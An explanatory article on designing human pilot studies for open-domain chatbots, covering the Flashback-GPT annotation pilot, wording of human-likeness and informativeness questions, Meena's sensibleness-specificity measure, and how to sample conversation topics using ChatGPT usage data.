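# Human pilot studies of open-domain chatbots: what ratings of human-likeness and informativeness show

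## What a human pilot study of a chatbot is

An open-domain dialogue system is a chatbot for conversation on any topic, with no fixed task to complete. Its replies can't be checked against a correct result, as a restaurant booking can, so researchers usually show them to people, called annotators, and ask questions about them. These include whether a reply looks like something a person wrote (human-likeness) and whether it adds anything to the conversation (informativeness). A reply such as "I don't know" can be human-like without being informative.

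A pilot study is a small first round of such judging. Researchers use it to check whether their questions, materials, annotators and procedure work before they pay for a larger main study meant to answer the research question. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, ran one with six annotators and two yes/no questions about replies in 120 threads from the Swedish internet forum Flashback.

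### Why people do the judging

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) uses an example to show what goes wrong when a computer scores replies. If a friend suggests going to the cinema tonight, you might answer that you hate films and want to do something active, or you might agree and mention that the film about Turing is out. Both are good replies, but they need not share any words.

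Dialogue researchers had by then borrowed their automatic scores from machine translation and summarisation, where a program compares a system's output with a human version, the reference. The best known of these scores is BLEU. For each length from one word to four, the program works out what proportion of word sequences the two texts share (P₁ to P₄). It then takes the geometric mean and multiplies it by a penalty b for replies that are too short:

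BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

If any of the four proportions is zero, the whole score is zero, unless the software adds a small smoothing constant. This is tolerable in translation, where good versions of a sentence resemble each other. In conversation, however, a sensible reply can score 0 because the speaker in the reference has a different opinion about films.

Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The conversations came from Twitter small talk and from technical help for the Ubuntu operating system. Each source supplied 20 conversations, each with five candidate replies: a random one from elsewhere in the data, three from different systems and one from a human writer. Liu and colleagues then compared nine automatic scores with the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation,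 which is 1 when two sets of scores give the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Twitter the best score, a version of BLEU that compares only single words and word pairs, reached 0.36. On the Ubuntu data no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. When they split the volunteers at random into two halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both sources.

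The 0.95 somewhat overstates how well people agree. Liu and colleagues had dropped two volunteers who agreed little with the rest, each half combined ratings from about a dozen people, and the random replies gave everyone some easy cases. Two individual annotators would agree much less. But these factors are too small to explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.36. Liu and colleagues conceded that the field would have to "always use human evaluations" if learning to score replies turned out to be as hard as learning to write them.

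Word overlap remains a weak measure for chatbots newer than those in that experiment. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected human ratings of replies by models that included GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. One rating was for how closely the content of each reply matched a reference by a professional scriptwriter. ROUGE, a family of overlap scores from summarisation, correlated with that rating at only 0.24 to 0.34, although overlap is supposed to capture similarity to a reference. Its correlation with annotators' judgements of whether the reply was a reasonable way to continue was at most 0.12, partly because they found most replies from every real model reasonable, which left little variation to track. However, the conditions were relatively favourable to overlap scores, because most of the conversations concerned tasks such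 as tutoring or planning a trip, where acceptable replies vary less than in open chat.

The serious rival to human annotators today is a large language model (LLM) with a prompt that tells it to act as judge. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in 46 percent of those from 2025, against 43 percent with human evaluation. Only 16 percent of that year's papers checked the judge against people. (BLEU was still the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue research.)

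The agreement between LLM judges and human raters varies widely across studies. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations with human scores above 0.6 for most LLM-based methods on three open-domain datasets, where word-overlap scores stayed below 0.4. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations between LLM and human ratings. Results were much weaker in the competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where the best system, the organisers' own baseline, averaged 0.17 over ten qualities of a conversation. The LLM judges that Subasic and colleagues tried on their scripted conversations got no higher than 0.40. Some of this spread has obvious causes. The competition excluded models of 13 billion parameters or more, and Subasic and colleagues mainly had their judges compare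 a reply with a reference, which is a strange way to judge open-ended chat. But a team with a new chatbot, a new question and perhaps a language other than English cannot know in advance which of these results will apply to it, so it needs human ratings of its own material even if it hopes to automate the main study.

Writing before LLM judges became common, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, ranked human evaluation well above automatic scores for accuracy, but found it costly, inconsistent and difficult to design well. The same annotator may give different scores in different moods, and the phrasing of a question can alter how sensitive a study is to real differences. A pilot can reveal these problems cheaply.

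### The basic terms

In the simplest design, an annotator reads the earlier messages of a conversation, called the context, and then judges the reply that follows. If the researchers prepare the contexts in advance, as Liu and colleagues and Norlund and Stenbom did, this is called static evaluation. The annotator can also judge a human reference reply, which a person wrote in the same context, so that researchers can compare the chatbot's results with a person's.

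In interactive evaluation, people judge a chatbot based on a live conversation with it. In a competition that Mendonça and colleagues describe, the organisers randomly assigned undergraduates to a chatbot and a topic, such as finding an apartment or talking about something silly. The students chatted for about 15 turns, then filled in a survey that asked, among other things, how empathetic and trustworthy the chatbot seemed.

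Several annotators usually judge each item, and they do not always agree. Researchers often combine their answers into a majority label, the answer that more than half of them gave. Three annotators answering a yes/no question always produce a majority, though the label may hide a two-to-one split. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that many teams treat such a label as a "silver label", a substitute for a true label that nobody has. To describe how much annotators agree, researchers often report chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what the annotators' overall answer rates would produce by chance.

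A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researchers say it measures. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat it as evidence of validity too, since annotators can misread a concept in the same way or share a false assumption. For example, if three annotators assumed that every curt reply came from a machine, they would agree with each other, but their ratings would measure curtness rather than human-likeness.

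### What makes a small study a pilot

Medical researchers have argued for years about what counts as a pilot study. Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) tried to settle the question in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, using a survey of trial specialists, two rounds of meetings and a check against 27 published studies. They define a pilot as a smaller version of all or part of a future study, run to learn whether the future study is feasible, whether to go ahead with it and how. Small size alone therefore doesn't make a study a pilot, although the word is also commonly used for a small, often opportunistic trial of whether a treatment works.

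The definition applies to chatbots with little change. Researchers run a pilot to answer questions about the study itself. The main study then needs enough replies and annotators to answer a question about the chatbot, such as whether people find it more informative than its predecessor. A pilot also produces percentages about the chatbot, but these should not be read as a small version of the main result, because the researchers have not yet finished testing the procedure that produced them. Eldridge and colleagues quote British guidance that a pilot need not be a "scale model" of the main study, as long as it addresses the main uncertainties.

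In a recent example, Subasic and colleagues ran two paid pilots before collecting their 153,578 labels, and changed their scales as a result. Participants found a five-point scale more confusing for similarity of style than for similarity of content, so the team cut the style scale to three levels. For reasonableness, the team had considered graded scales and head-to-head comparisons. But annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, and the team concluded that forcing a choice would add noise, so they used a yes-or-no question. They also used a pilot to determine how much work the task involved and what to pay for it. If they had learned all this after the main collection, they would have had to discard labels.

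The study materials also need testing. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers to test the annotation interface and ask annotators how to make it more intuitive or efficient, including its keyboard shortcuts.

### The Flashback pilot

Flashback is a Swedish forum that opened in 1996 and became one of the country's most popular social media sites. It covers everything from computing to travel and is known for anonymous talk about drugs and conspiracy theories. Norlund and Stenbom trained a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, on a complete, unfiltered copy of the forum, with some 55 million posts in nearly two million threads. Their model, Flashback-GPT, has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and follows the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019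 model. To their knowledge, it was the first large generative model trained to converse in Swedish. It is tiny compared with the chatbots of 2026, and its scores are now of historical interest.

The pilot study tested how far the model could take part in forum discussions on varied subjects. The researchers picked 120 threads held out of the training data, spread over 12 of the forum's top-level sections, and cut each thread down to its first two or three posts. They then made a second version of each thread, replacing the last post (the human reference reply) with a reply from the model, for a total of 240 items.

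Six annotators worked in two groups of three. Each group judged 60 threads with generated endings and 60 with the original endings, in shuffled order and "with no overlap", so every item had three judges. Norlund and Stenbom do not say whether any annotator saw both versions of the same thread. This matters because an annotator who saw both would know that one was machine-generated.

For each item, the annotators answered two questions, quoted here in the paper's English wording. The first was "Is there any indication that the last message was not written by a human?", and a reply counted as human-like if the majority answered no. The second was "Do you think that the last message adds information to the discussion?", and a reply counted as informative if the majority answered yes.

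The annotators worked from a Swedish guideline, which stated that the project concerned a new chatbot built to imitate people in discussion forums and that some of the last messages were machine-made. It listed false statements, contradictions and anything one would not expect from a Flashback user as signs of a machine. Annotators who were unsure about a fact were not to look it up but to answer "0", meaning no sign of a machine. In one of the published threads, a 19-year-old asks whether you must be 20 to order tax-free vodka to your seat on a plane, and the model replies that you need not be 20 to buy spirits there. An annotator who did not know the rules could not count that claim as a sign of a machine. For the second question, the guideline gave examples of messages that add little, such as a moderator's note that the thread is closed, or the advice "solve the equation" to someone who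 has asked how to solve one.

Norlund and Stenbom also restricted the material, so that annotators could not spot the model by surface patterns alone:

- The model's method of composing replies tends to favour short ones, so they used only threads whose last human post had at most 200 characters.
- The model could handle 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they excluded contexts longer than 350 to leave room for a reply.
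- The model often garbled quotations of earlier posts, so they removed quotations from the human replies and stopped the model from producing any.

The model also tended to imitate moderators locking duplicate threads, so the researchers banned certain words, including "mod". They also blocked it from repeating any three-token sequence from the context or from its own reply. The annotators therefore judged the model with some of its faults already suppressed.

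The results below are percentages of the 120 replies of each kind. The unanimity rows give the share of threads on which all three annotators gave the same answer.

| | Model replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like, by majority | 68% | 95% |
| Unanimous on the first question | 48% | 79% |
| Informative, by majority | 48% | 83% |
| Unanimous on the second question | 52% | 74% |
| Both human-like and informative | 46% | 83% |

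Norlund and Stenbom described the aim of their pilot as "early indications rather than definite results" and as guidance for bigger studies. Their summary says the pilot indicates that the model can "often" respond in a way that is both human-like and informative on a diverse set of topics. "Often" is generous, since the combined figure was 46 percent. The three most popular forum sections, which together made up 41 percent of the training data, all scored below average on this combined measure, but Norlund and Stenbom said the sample was too small for statistically significant conclusions. They did not compare the model with any other chatbot or report chance-corrected agreement.

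At the end of the task, each annotator wrote a few sentences about what gave the chatbot away. They described its answers as short and direct, with less venting of opinion than people's. The model also sometimes misunderstood questions completely or drifted to a related but irrelevant topic.

Annotators agreed much less about the human-likeness of the model's replies than about that of the human replies, so Norlund and Stenbom thought the first question could be clearer. They also suggested that a future study might need only the second question, since only two of the generated replies and none of the human ones were rated informative but not human-like.

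## Writing the questions annotators answer

Norlund and Stenbom thought their question about human-likeness could be clearer. A team that wants to improve on it will find that other researchers have used the label "human-likeness" for quite different questions, and that the same is true of "informativeness".

Researchers who study computer-written text often use different names and definitions for the qualities they ask people to judge. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found more than 200 terms for these qualities and called the state of human evaluation "extremely confused". Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024), in *QCET*, still found widely differing names and definitions. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that two experiments that both report "fluency" may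 have measured different things. For chatbots, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria. "Fluency" was the second most popular, but in nearly half of the cases it meant grammaticality or naturalness.

Researchers need to publish the exact question, along with any guideline that changes its meaning. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of an evaluation, distinguishes between judging a text in its own right, relative to the input (for a chatbot, the context), and relative to something outside the system. This distinction also helps when drafting questions. An annotator can judge a reply's grammar without reading the conversation, but needs the context to say whether the reply adds anything and outside knowledge to say whether it is true.

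### Four questions about human-likeness

One reply that Norlund and Stenbom published shows how much a question's wording can matter. A forum user wants to solve 5 sin 4x = 3 sin 2x. Another user posts the identity sin 2a = 2 sin a cos a and says it basically gives the answer. Flashback-GPT replies, "You should multiply both sides with cos(a)." This is bad advice. The identity helps because it turns sin 4x into 2 sin 2x cos 2x, so sin 2x appears on both sides.

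The Flashback annotators looked for "any indication" that a human had not written the message. One sign was enough to fail a reply, and a reply with no signs passed, however dull it was. The guideline listed false statements among the signs, so an annotator who remembered some trigonometry could fail this reply, while one who was unsure had to pass it. The two would then disagree because one knew more trigonometry, even if they had the same idea of what a human-like reply is.

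Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked whether a reply looked like one "that a human might give in the provided context". Both annotators could say yes to the trigonometry reply under this wording, because people often give bad maths advice on forums. The word "might" means annotators only have to judge whether a person could have written the reply, without guessing who did.

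In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed annotators two whole conversations side by side and asked, "Which speaker sounds more human?" Annotators had to choose one, even if both speakers sounded human or neither did. The word "sounds" directs attention to style, and an annotator who sees a whole conversation will also notice if a speaker keeps repeating itself, but one piece of bad maths advice would probably have little effect on the choice.

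In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with a bot and then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements. One began, "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot". This statement concerns how easy the bot was to detect, but the instructions had already told workers they would be talking to chatbots. A worker might agree simply because they knew they were talking to one, or might try to imagine not knowing.

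The chatbot statement gave the least repeatable results of the seven. Ji and colleagues ran the study twice with the same ten models and correlated the models' average scores, after adjusting for strict and lenient workers. The correlation was 0.65 for this statement and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the other six. Without the adjustment it was 0.78, still the lowest. The model that came first on this statement in the first run came fourth in the second. Ji and colleagues did not try another wording, so we can't tell whether the wording caused the low correlation.

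The models also scored much lower on this statement than on one calling their English "fluent and natural". In the first run, one model averaged 64.5 out of 100 for fluency but only 25.6 for not being an obvious chatbot. People can evidently find a bot's English natural and still be sure it is a bot, so "natural" is a poor substitute for "human-like" in a question.

A team that wants to know whether readers would take the chatbot for a person should ask them directly who they think wrote the message. A team more interested in faults could ask separately about contradictions, false statements and misunderstandings. The Flashback question combined both aims, which may be one reason its annotators agreed less about the model's replies than about the human ones.

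### Four meanings of informativeness

The second Flashback question was whether the last message added information to the discussion. The Swedish guideline was somewhat stricter than the published English wording, since annotators were to answer "0" if the message did not add *särskilt mycket* ("particularly much"). The advice to multiply by cos(a) was new to the thread, so a reader who did not see that it was wrong could well decide that it added information.

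*Response Generation with Context-Aware Prompt Learning* (Gu, Yoo and Lee, 2021) defined informativeness as how well a reply includes "non-trivial information". Three workers compared each pair of replies, one from the paper's own system and one from a rival. The definition encourages people to look for concrete details. In one sample conversation, a customer asks what kinds of beer a bar has, and the system answers, "We have the Imperial Porter. It's our standard beer." Gu and colleagues cite these details as an example of the system's informativeness, though nobody could check them because the bar does not exist.

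Their results also leave it unclear whether workers judged the criteria separately. Against each of three rivals, the system's win rates on informativeness, coherence and fluency differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The system may have been better in all three respects by about the same amount, or workers may have picked a favourite and then preferred it on everything. A pilot can test whether workers separate the criteria by including some pairs in which one reply is clearly better written and the other clearly says more.

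*HYBRIDIALOGUE* (Nakamura, Levy and colleagues, 2022) defines informativeness as accuracy compared with a human-written answer. Its conversations consist of factual questions about Wikipedia text and tables. For example, when a user asked in which year Spain's immigrant population grew by 700,000, a model answered 1998, while the human answer was 2005. The wrong year fails under this definition, but it might well count as added information under the Flashback guideline, which told annotators not to look facts up.

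Nakamura and colleagues tested two versions of a model on 200 questions, with ratings from 1 to 5. The version given the relevant Wikipedia material scored higher on informativeness than the other (3.49 against 3.13), but lower on coherence (3.59 against 3.88) and fluency (3.68 against 3.98). The definition suits questions that have one right answer. In open conversation it would have the same main weakness as word-overlap scores, since a good reply could lose marks for differing from the one a person happened to write.

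Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, on a later Google chatbot, tied the term to outside sources instead:

Informativeness = replies with claims about the external world that known sources support ÷ all replies

They also report "groundedness", which has the same numerator as informativeness but counts only replies with claims about the external world in the denominator. If a chatbot gives 100 replies, 60 make such claims, and sources support 45 of those 60, its informativeness is 45 percent and its groundedness is 75 percent. If it made one supported claim and said "That's a great idea" in the other 99 replies, its informativeness would be 1 percent and its groundedness 100 percent.

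This definition excludes a lot of what people value in a conversation. Someone who asks a forum which motorcycle to buy may learn most from an owner's account of two breakdowns, which no source can support. The definition also requires annotators to do research. This is feasible for a few dozen replies in a small pilot, but the team should time the work before planning a main study around it.

### How the Meena team chose its questions

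Adiwardana and colleagues introduced Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Before testing any chatbot, they ran several rounds of pilot studies on what to ask crowd workers and how to phrase the instructions. They settled on two yes/no questions. Workers found these easy to understand, additional questions gave no extra information, and more subjective questions lowered agreement among workers.

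The first question was whether the reply made sense in context. Workers had to say no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If a reply passed, they then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", for instance, the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is specific. Replies that did not make sense automatically counted as not specific. The team then averaged the two percentages:

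SSA (sensibleness and specificity average) = (% sensible + % specific) ÷ 2

To show why one question was not enough, the team built a trivial program called GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39 percent of DialoGPT's, so averaging the two measures gave GenericBot 35 percent and DialoGPT 51 percent.

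Researchers can repeat this test in any pilot with almost no extra work by mixing some "I don't know" replies among the others. If those replies score well, the questions favor safe answers. The Flashback question about signs of a machine would probably have this problem, since a short, evasive reply gives an annotator little to object to.

Five workers labelled each of 1,477 replies in every test of a Meena model. On average, they agreed 76 percent of the time on sensibleness and 66 percent on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues considered this reasonable for subjective questions whose answers they used only in aggregate. The questions had already been through several rounds of piloting, so better phrasing is unlikely to remove most disagreement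 for other teams.

Workers judged 94 percent of human replies sensible but only 69 percent specific. A chatbot that scored 75 percent on specificity would therefore be above the human level, which would be hard to see unless the same test included human replies.

As a final check, the team had workers judge directly whether replies were human-like, using the "might give" wording. They plotted these results against SSA, with one point for each chatbot and one for humans. A straight line through the points accounted for 96% of the variation in the human-likeness results (R² = 0.96). The team took this as evidence that SSA captures important aspects of human-likeness.

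The same relationship may not hold for other chatbots. Each data point was an entire system, and there were only a handful, ranging from weak chatbots to people. Two measures that both broadly track quality will tend to correlate over such a range, but they may still disagree about which of two similar chatbots is better. The figure also doesn't show whether they agree on individual replies.

The check also left out two chatbots that might not have fitted the line, Mitsuku and the Chinese XiaoIce, because it used prepared contexts and the team could test these two only in live conversation. Volunteers said XiaoIce displayed empathy and personality, which many people would call human-like, yet its SSA was just 31 percent. The team acknowledged that SSA does not cover empathy. It also listed as an advantage that SSA penalises boring and vague replies more than the direct question does. The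 two measures therefore reward different things, and a bland but plausible chatbot could do better on the direct question than on SSA.

By 2022, Google's researchers had found that the two questions were no longer enough. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. The reply that you first pick it up and then throw it is sensible and specific, but not very useful. They added a third yes/no question, which asked whether a reply was interesting. Workers were to judge this by whether the reply would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or was unexpected, witty or insightful.

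### Choosing a wording by agreement

The Meena team preferred questions that people answered consistently. Li and colleagues had already developed a formal procedure for finding such questions. They wrote 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was. For each of two datasets, they hand-picked one conversation between two people and paired it with one between a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot. They collected about 20 annotations per question and kept the wordings for which the largest share of annotators chose the same speaker.

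Wording seemed to matter a great deal. For interestingness, agreement ranged from 69.6 percent for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" to 86.7 percent for a question that told annotators to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring. For human-likeness, agreement was 76.9 percent for both "sounds more human" and "sounds more like a real person", and 71.4 percent for a question that told annotators to suppose that one speaker was human and the other a bot, and asked which was the human. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) later reused two of the winning questions word for word, because Li and colleagues had optimised them for agreement.

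However, 20 annotations are too few to support such a ranking. The 95 percent margin of error around 77 percent is about 18 points in either direction. Even the 17-point gap between the best and worst questions on interestingness has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. A team would need roughly 90 annotations per wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. It should spread them over many conversations, because with a single pair, a question may come out ahead due to some peculiarity of those two conversations.

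A more basic objection is that annotators may agree on a question because it draws their attention to something superficial. Almost everyone would agree on which of two speakers wrote more words, but the answer would be little help in judging how human either one was. The weak chatbot's most obvious fault in this experiment was repetition, so the procedure may have favoured questions that made people notice repetition. Such questions would not help to compare two chatbots that rarely repeat themselves. Li and colleagues accepted part of this objection, writing that high agreement makes it more likely that people understand a question the same way, but does not guarantee that they understand it as the researcher intended.

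Agreement is still useful for discarding bad questions. If annotators split evenly on a pair where one speaker is plainly a malfunctioning bot, they are probably reading the question in different ways. The team should choose among the remaining questions by another test. For example, it could write pairs of replies that are equally long and fluent but differ in the quality it cares about, and see which question's answers reflect the difference. Li and colleagues also strongly encouraged annotators to give a short reason for each choice. In a pilot, a few dozen such reasons can show whether people are responding to content or to something like spelling. Li and colleagues also ran their best questions on conversations in which both speakers were the same model, and the answers split close to 50–50, as they should.

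### Could one question replace two?

Norlund and Stenbom's published percentages make it possible to check their suggestion that the question about informativeness might be enough, even for a study meant to measure both qualities. For the model's replies, subtraction gives the full table:

| Model replies | Informative | Not informative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 46% | 22% | 68% |
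| Not human-like | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Total | 48% | 52% | 100% |

The suggestion works in one direction, from informativeness to human-likeness. Annotators found about 57 replies informative, and all but two of these were also human-like. A team that only wants to know how many replies are both can ask about informativeness alone, though this overestimates the answer by about two points.

About 42 percent of the uninformative replies were human-like (22 out of 52), so without the first question, on human-likeness, it would be hard to guess which ones were. The 22 percent of replies that were plausible but added little would be lumped together with the 30 percent that also showed signs of a machine, though the two faults need different remedies. When Norlund and Stenbom set up the model, they picked a method of generating text that balanced "short uninformative responses" against "longer incoherent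 ramblings". If they measured only informativeness and a later version scored worse, they would not know in which direction to adjust it.

The comparison with people would also lose information. Among the human replies, 83 percent were both human-like and informative, 12 percent were only human-like, none were only informative and 5 percent were neither. So about 70 percent of people's uninformative replies were rated human-like, compared with 42 percent of the model's.

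The nearly empty cell in the table, for replies rated informative but not human-like, may also hold a larger share of replies in other studies. Only two of the 120 replies fell there, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The same annotators answered both questions about each reply, so those who had just judged a reply to be machine-written may have been reluctant to rate it as informative. The guideline also overlapped, since an irrelevant message could count both as something a Flashback user would not say and as adding nothing. Most importantly, the result depends on the model. Flashback-GPT often misunderstood the question, which made its replies both odd and useless. A chatbot of 2026 is more likely to give a correct, neatly organised explanation that no Flashback user would bother to write, and that reply would be informative but not human-like.

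A pilot should therefore ask both questions about every reply and decide whether to drop one only after the table is complete. The second question probably adds little work, because annotators spend most of their effort reading the thread. Meena's procedure would not show whether the cell is empty, because it scores any reply that makes no sense as not specific without asking annotators. To find out whether the first answer influences the second, the team can reverse the order of the questions for half of the annotators, or give each question to a different group.

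### Questions that no longer separate chatbots

A question also becomes useless when nearly every reply passes. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argue in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that this has happened to questions about fluency and relevance. In one of their examples, one speaker says they are chatting with clients on the internet, and the other asks what kind of service they provide. The older chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?" Two language models from 2024 gave fluent, relevant answers.

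Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso tested their argument by having three members of their laboratory rate the fluency of 100 short conversations generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The raters agreed perfectly because none of them found a fault, so their ratings could not be used to tell which conversations were better. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso recommend looking at coherence (whether a conversation contradicts itself) and common sense instead.

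The case against rating fluency is convincing for large models writing in English, but the experiment was small and defined fluency only as correct writing without grammatical errors. A team testing a small model in a less common language may still find many such errors. The proposed replacements may also soon stop being useful, because most of the GPT-3.5 conversations already passed on coherence and common sense, and newer models will probably do better. Subasic and colleagues had the same problem with reasonableness.

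A pilot should therefore report how often annotators gave each answer, separately for each chatbot and for the human replies. If nearly every reply passes, the team can make the question stricter, as the Flashback guideline did with "particularly much", or replace it with a harder one, as Google did when it added interestingness. Enlarging the sample instead is expensive. If two chatbots pass on 97 and 99 out of 100 replies, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a main study would need more than a thousand replies from each to reliably detect a real gap of that size.

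## Choosing topics, contexts and replies to judge

Once a team has settled its questions, it has to decide which conversations and replies annotators will see. To test a claim about what Norlund and Stenbom call "a diverse set of topics", a team needs a sampling plan. The team defines the population of conversations it wants to describe, divides it into topic groups and draws contexts at random from each group.

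### Dividing conversations into topics

The Flashback pilot sampled 120 of the forum's threads, using 12 of its 16 named top-level sections as the groups. Norlund and Stenbom do not say how many threads came from each section. If they took ten from each, the Travels section made up 8 percent of the sample, although it holds less than 1 percent of the forum's posts.

Equal groups make it easier to compare topics. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* took this approach in a 2026 experiment with 90 opening messages for each of ten topics. But an equal split doesn't show how often a typical user would get a good reply. For that, the team has to weight each group's result by the group's share of real use:

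overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

p is the pass rate in a group and w is the group's share of use, with the shares adding up to 1. The team can draw the same number of contexts from every group and apply the weights afterwards. Flashback-GPT did worse than average in the three most popular sections, so weighting equal-sized groups by their number of posts would probably have lowered its combined score.

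The shares also depend on whether the team counts posts or threads. Politics has 14 percent of Flashback's posts but only 6 percent of its threads, because a politics thread averages about 62 posts. Computer & IT has 9 percent of the posts and 17 percent of the threads. Threads would be the better unit because the pilot used only the beginnings of threads.

Some kinds of message are so rare that a random sample contains too few to study. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages in a random sample needed memory of earlier conversations. The researchers therefore searched 11,581 other messages and added 364 that needed it, but they calculated every rate describing ordinary use from the random sample alone. A chatbot team could do the same for conversations about bereavement, for example.

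### What people ask chatbots

For a general-purpose chatbot, OpenAI's usage data are a good starting point for weighting topics. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort about 1.1 million messages into 24 categories, which they combined into seven topics. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for about 77 percent of use.

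OpenAI updated the figures in October 2026. That September, practical guidance made up 28.1 percent of ChatGPT requests, writing 21.4 percent, images and other media 8.8 percent and technical help 4.6 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Seeking information made up about one in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). The remaining requests, roughly 16 percent, were self-expression, which includes small talk, and messages that fit no other topic.

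A team should take all its weights from the same edition of the data. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and revised the earlier months. In the 2025 study, 73 percent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, while in the revised series the share for September 2026 is 67.8 percent. Comparing the two figures would suggest that work use had grown, but within the revised series it fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent over 27 months.

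The data cover only adults with individual accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Worldwide shares may also be wrong for a particular country. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia accounted for 7.8 percent of messages worldwide but more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A team that samples only English conversations should therefore say so in its claim.

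OpenAI's topics are also very broad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that "seeking information" covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. A team drawing a dozen contexts from that topic should spread them over several subtopics.

A topic's share of conversations can change a lot depending on how it is defined. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a US panel, health was the main topic of 10 percent of conversations, but 22 percent involved health in some way, including emotional support. In the same data, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so a sample from a single month could be misleading.

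### Where the conversations come from

The easiest way to collect conversations is to let participants talk about whatever they like, and Ji and colleagues got fairly repeatable scores this way. But it doesn't produce much variety, because strangers with nothing in particular to discuss tend to make small talk. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2022) examined conversations that Google had collected to evaluate Meena, in which participants weren't told what to discuss. Two annotators sorted them into everyday types of conversation, such as gossip, complaining and making plans. Both labelled 44 of 50 conversations with Meena as mainly small talk. They did the same for 49 of 50 conversations between two people, so participants' ideas about chatbots were probably not the main cause.

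People tolerate vague answers and sudden changes of subject in small talk, so Doğruöz and Skantze suspected that tests based on it made chatbots look better than they were. In their pilot, one tester held 16 types of conversation, each once with Facebook's Blender and once with another person. When the tester tried to decide with Blender how to spend 1,000 dollars, Blender ended up asking whether the tester had any pets. Five judges compared each pair of conversations on a scale from −3 (definitely the chatbot) to 3 (definitely the human). They strongly favoured the human on almost every type, and the main exceptions were gossip and persuasion. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* had found that judges preferred Blender to people in 49 percent of comparisons.

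However, the pilot's scores don't show that Blender was any better at small talk than at other types of conversation. On coherence, the human's average lead was 2.2 points for small talk and almost the same across the other 15 types. The difference from the earlier result may therefore have another cause, such as the tester knowing which partner was the chatbot or the pilot using a smaller version of Blender. The finding that "just chat" produces small talk is much better supported. It means that a chatbot that does well in such a test has shown only that it can make small talk, which is a minor part of what people now use chatbots for.

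Mendonça and colleagues got more variety by assigning topics at random. Besides the apartment search and the silly conversation, the topics included handing in homework late, plans for the evening, a subject the students wanted to learn about and something on their mind. They also assigned chatbots at random. If students had chosen for themselves, they might have taken their serious questions to the chatbot they trusted most, which would have made the scores hard to compare. The test set had only 120 conversations for six chatbots and six topics, or about three per combination, which is far too few to show which chatbot is best at which topic.

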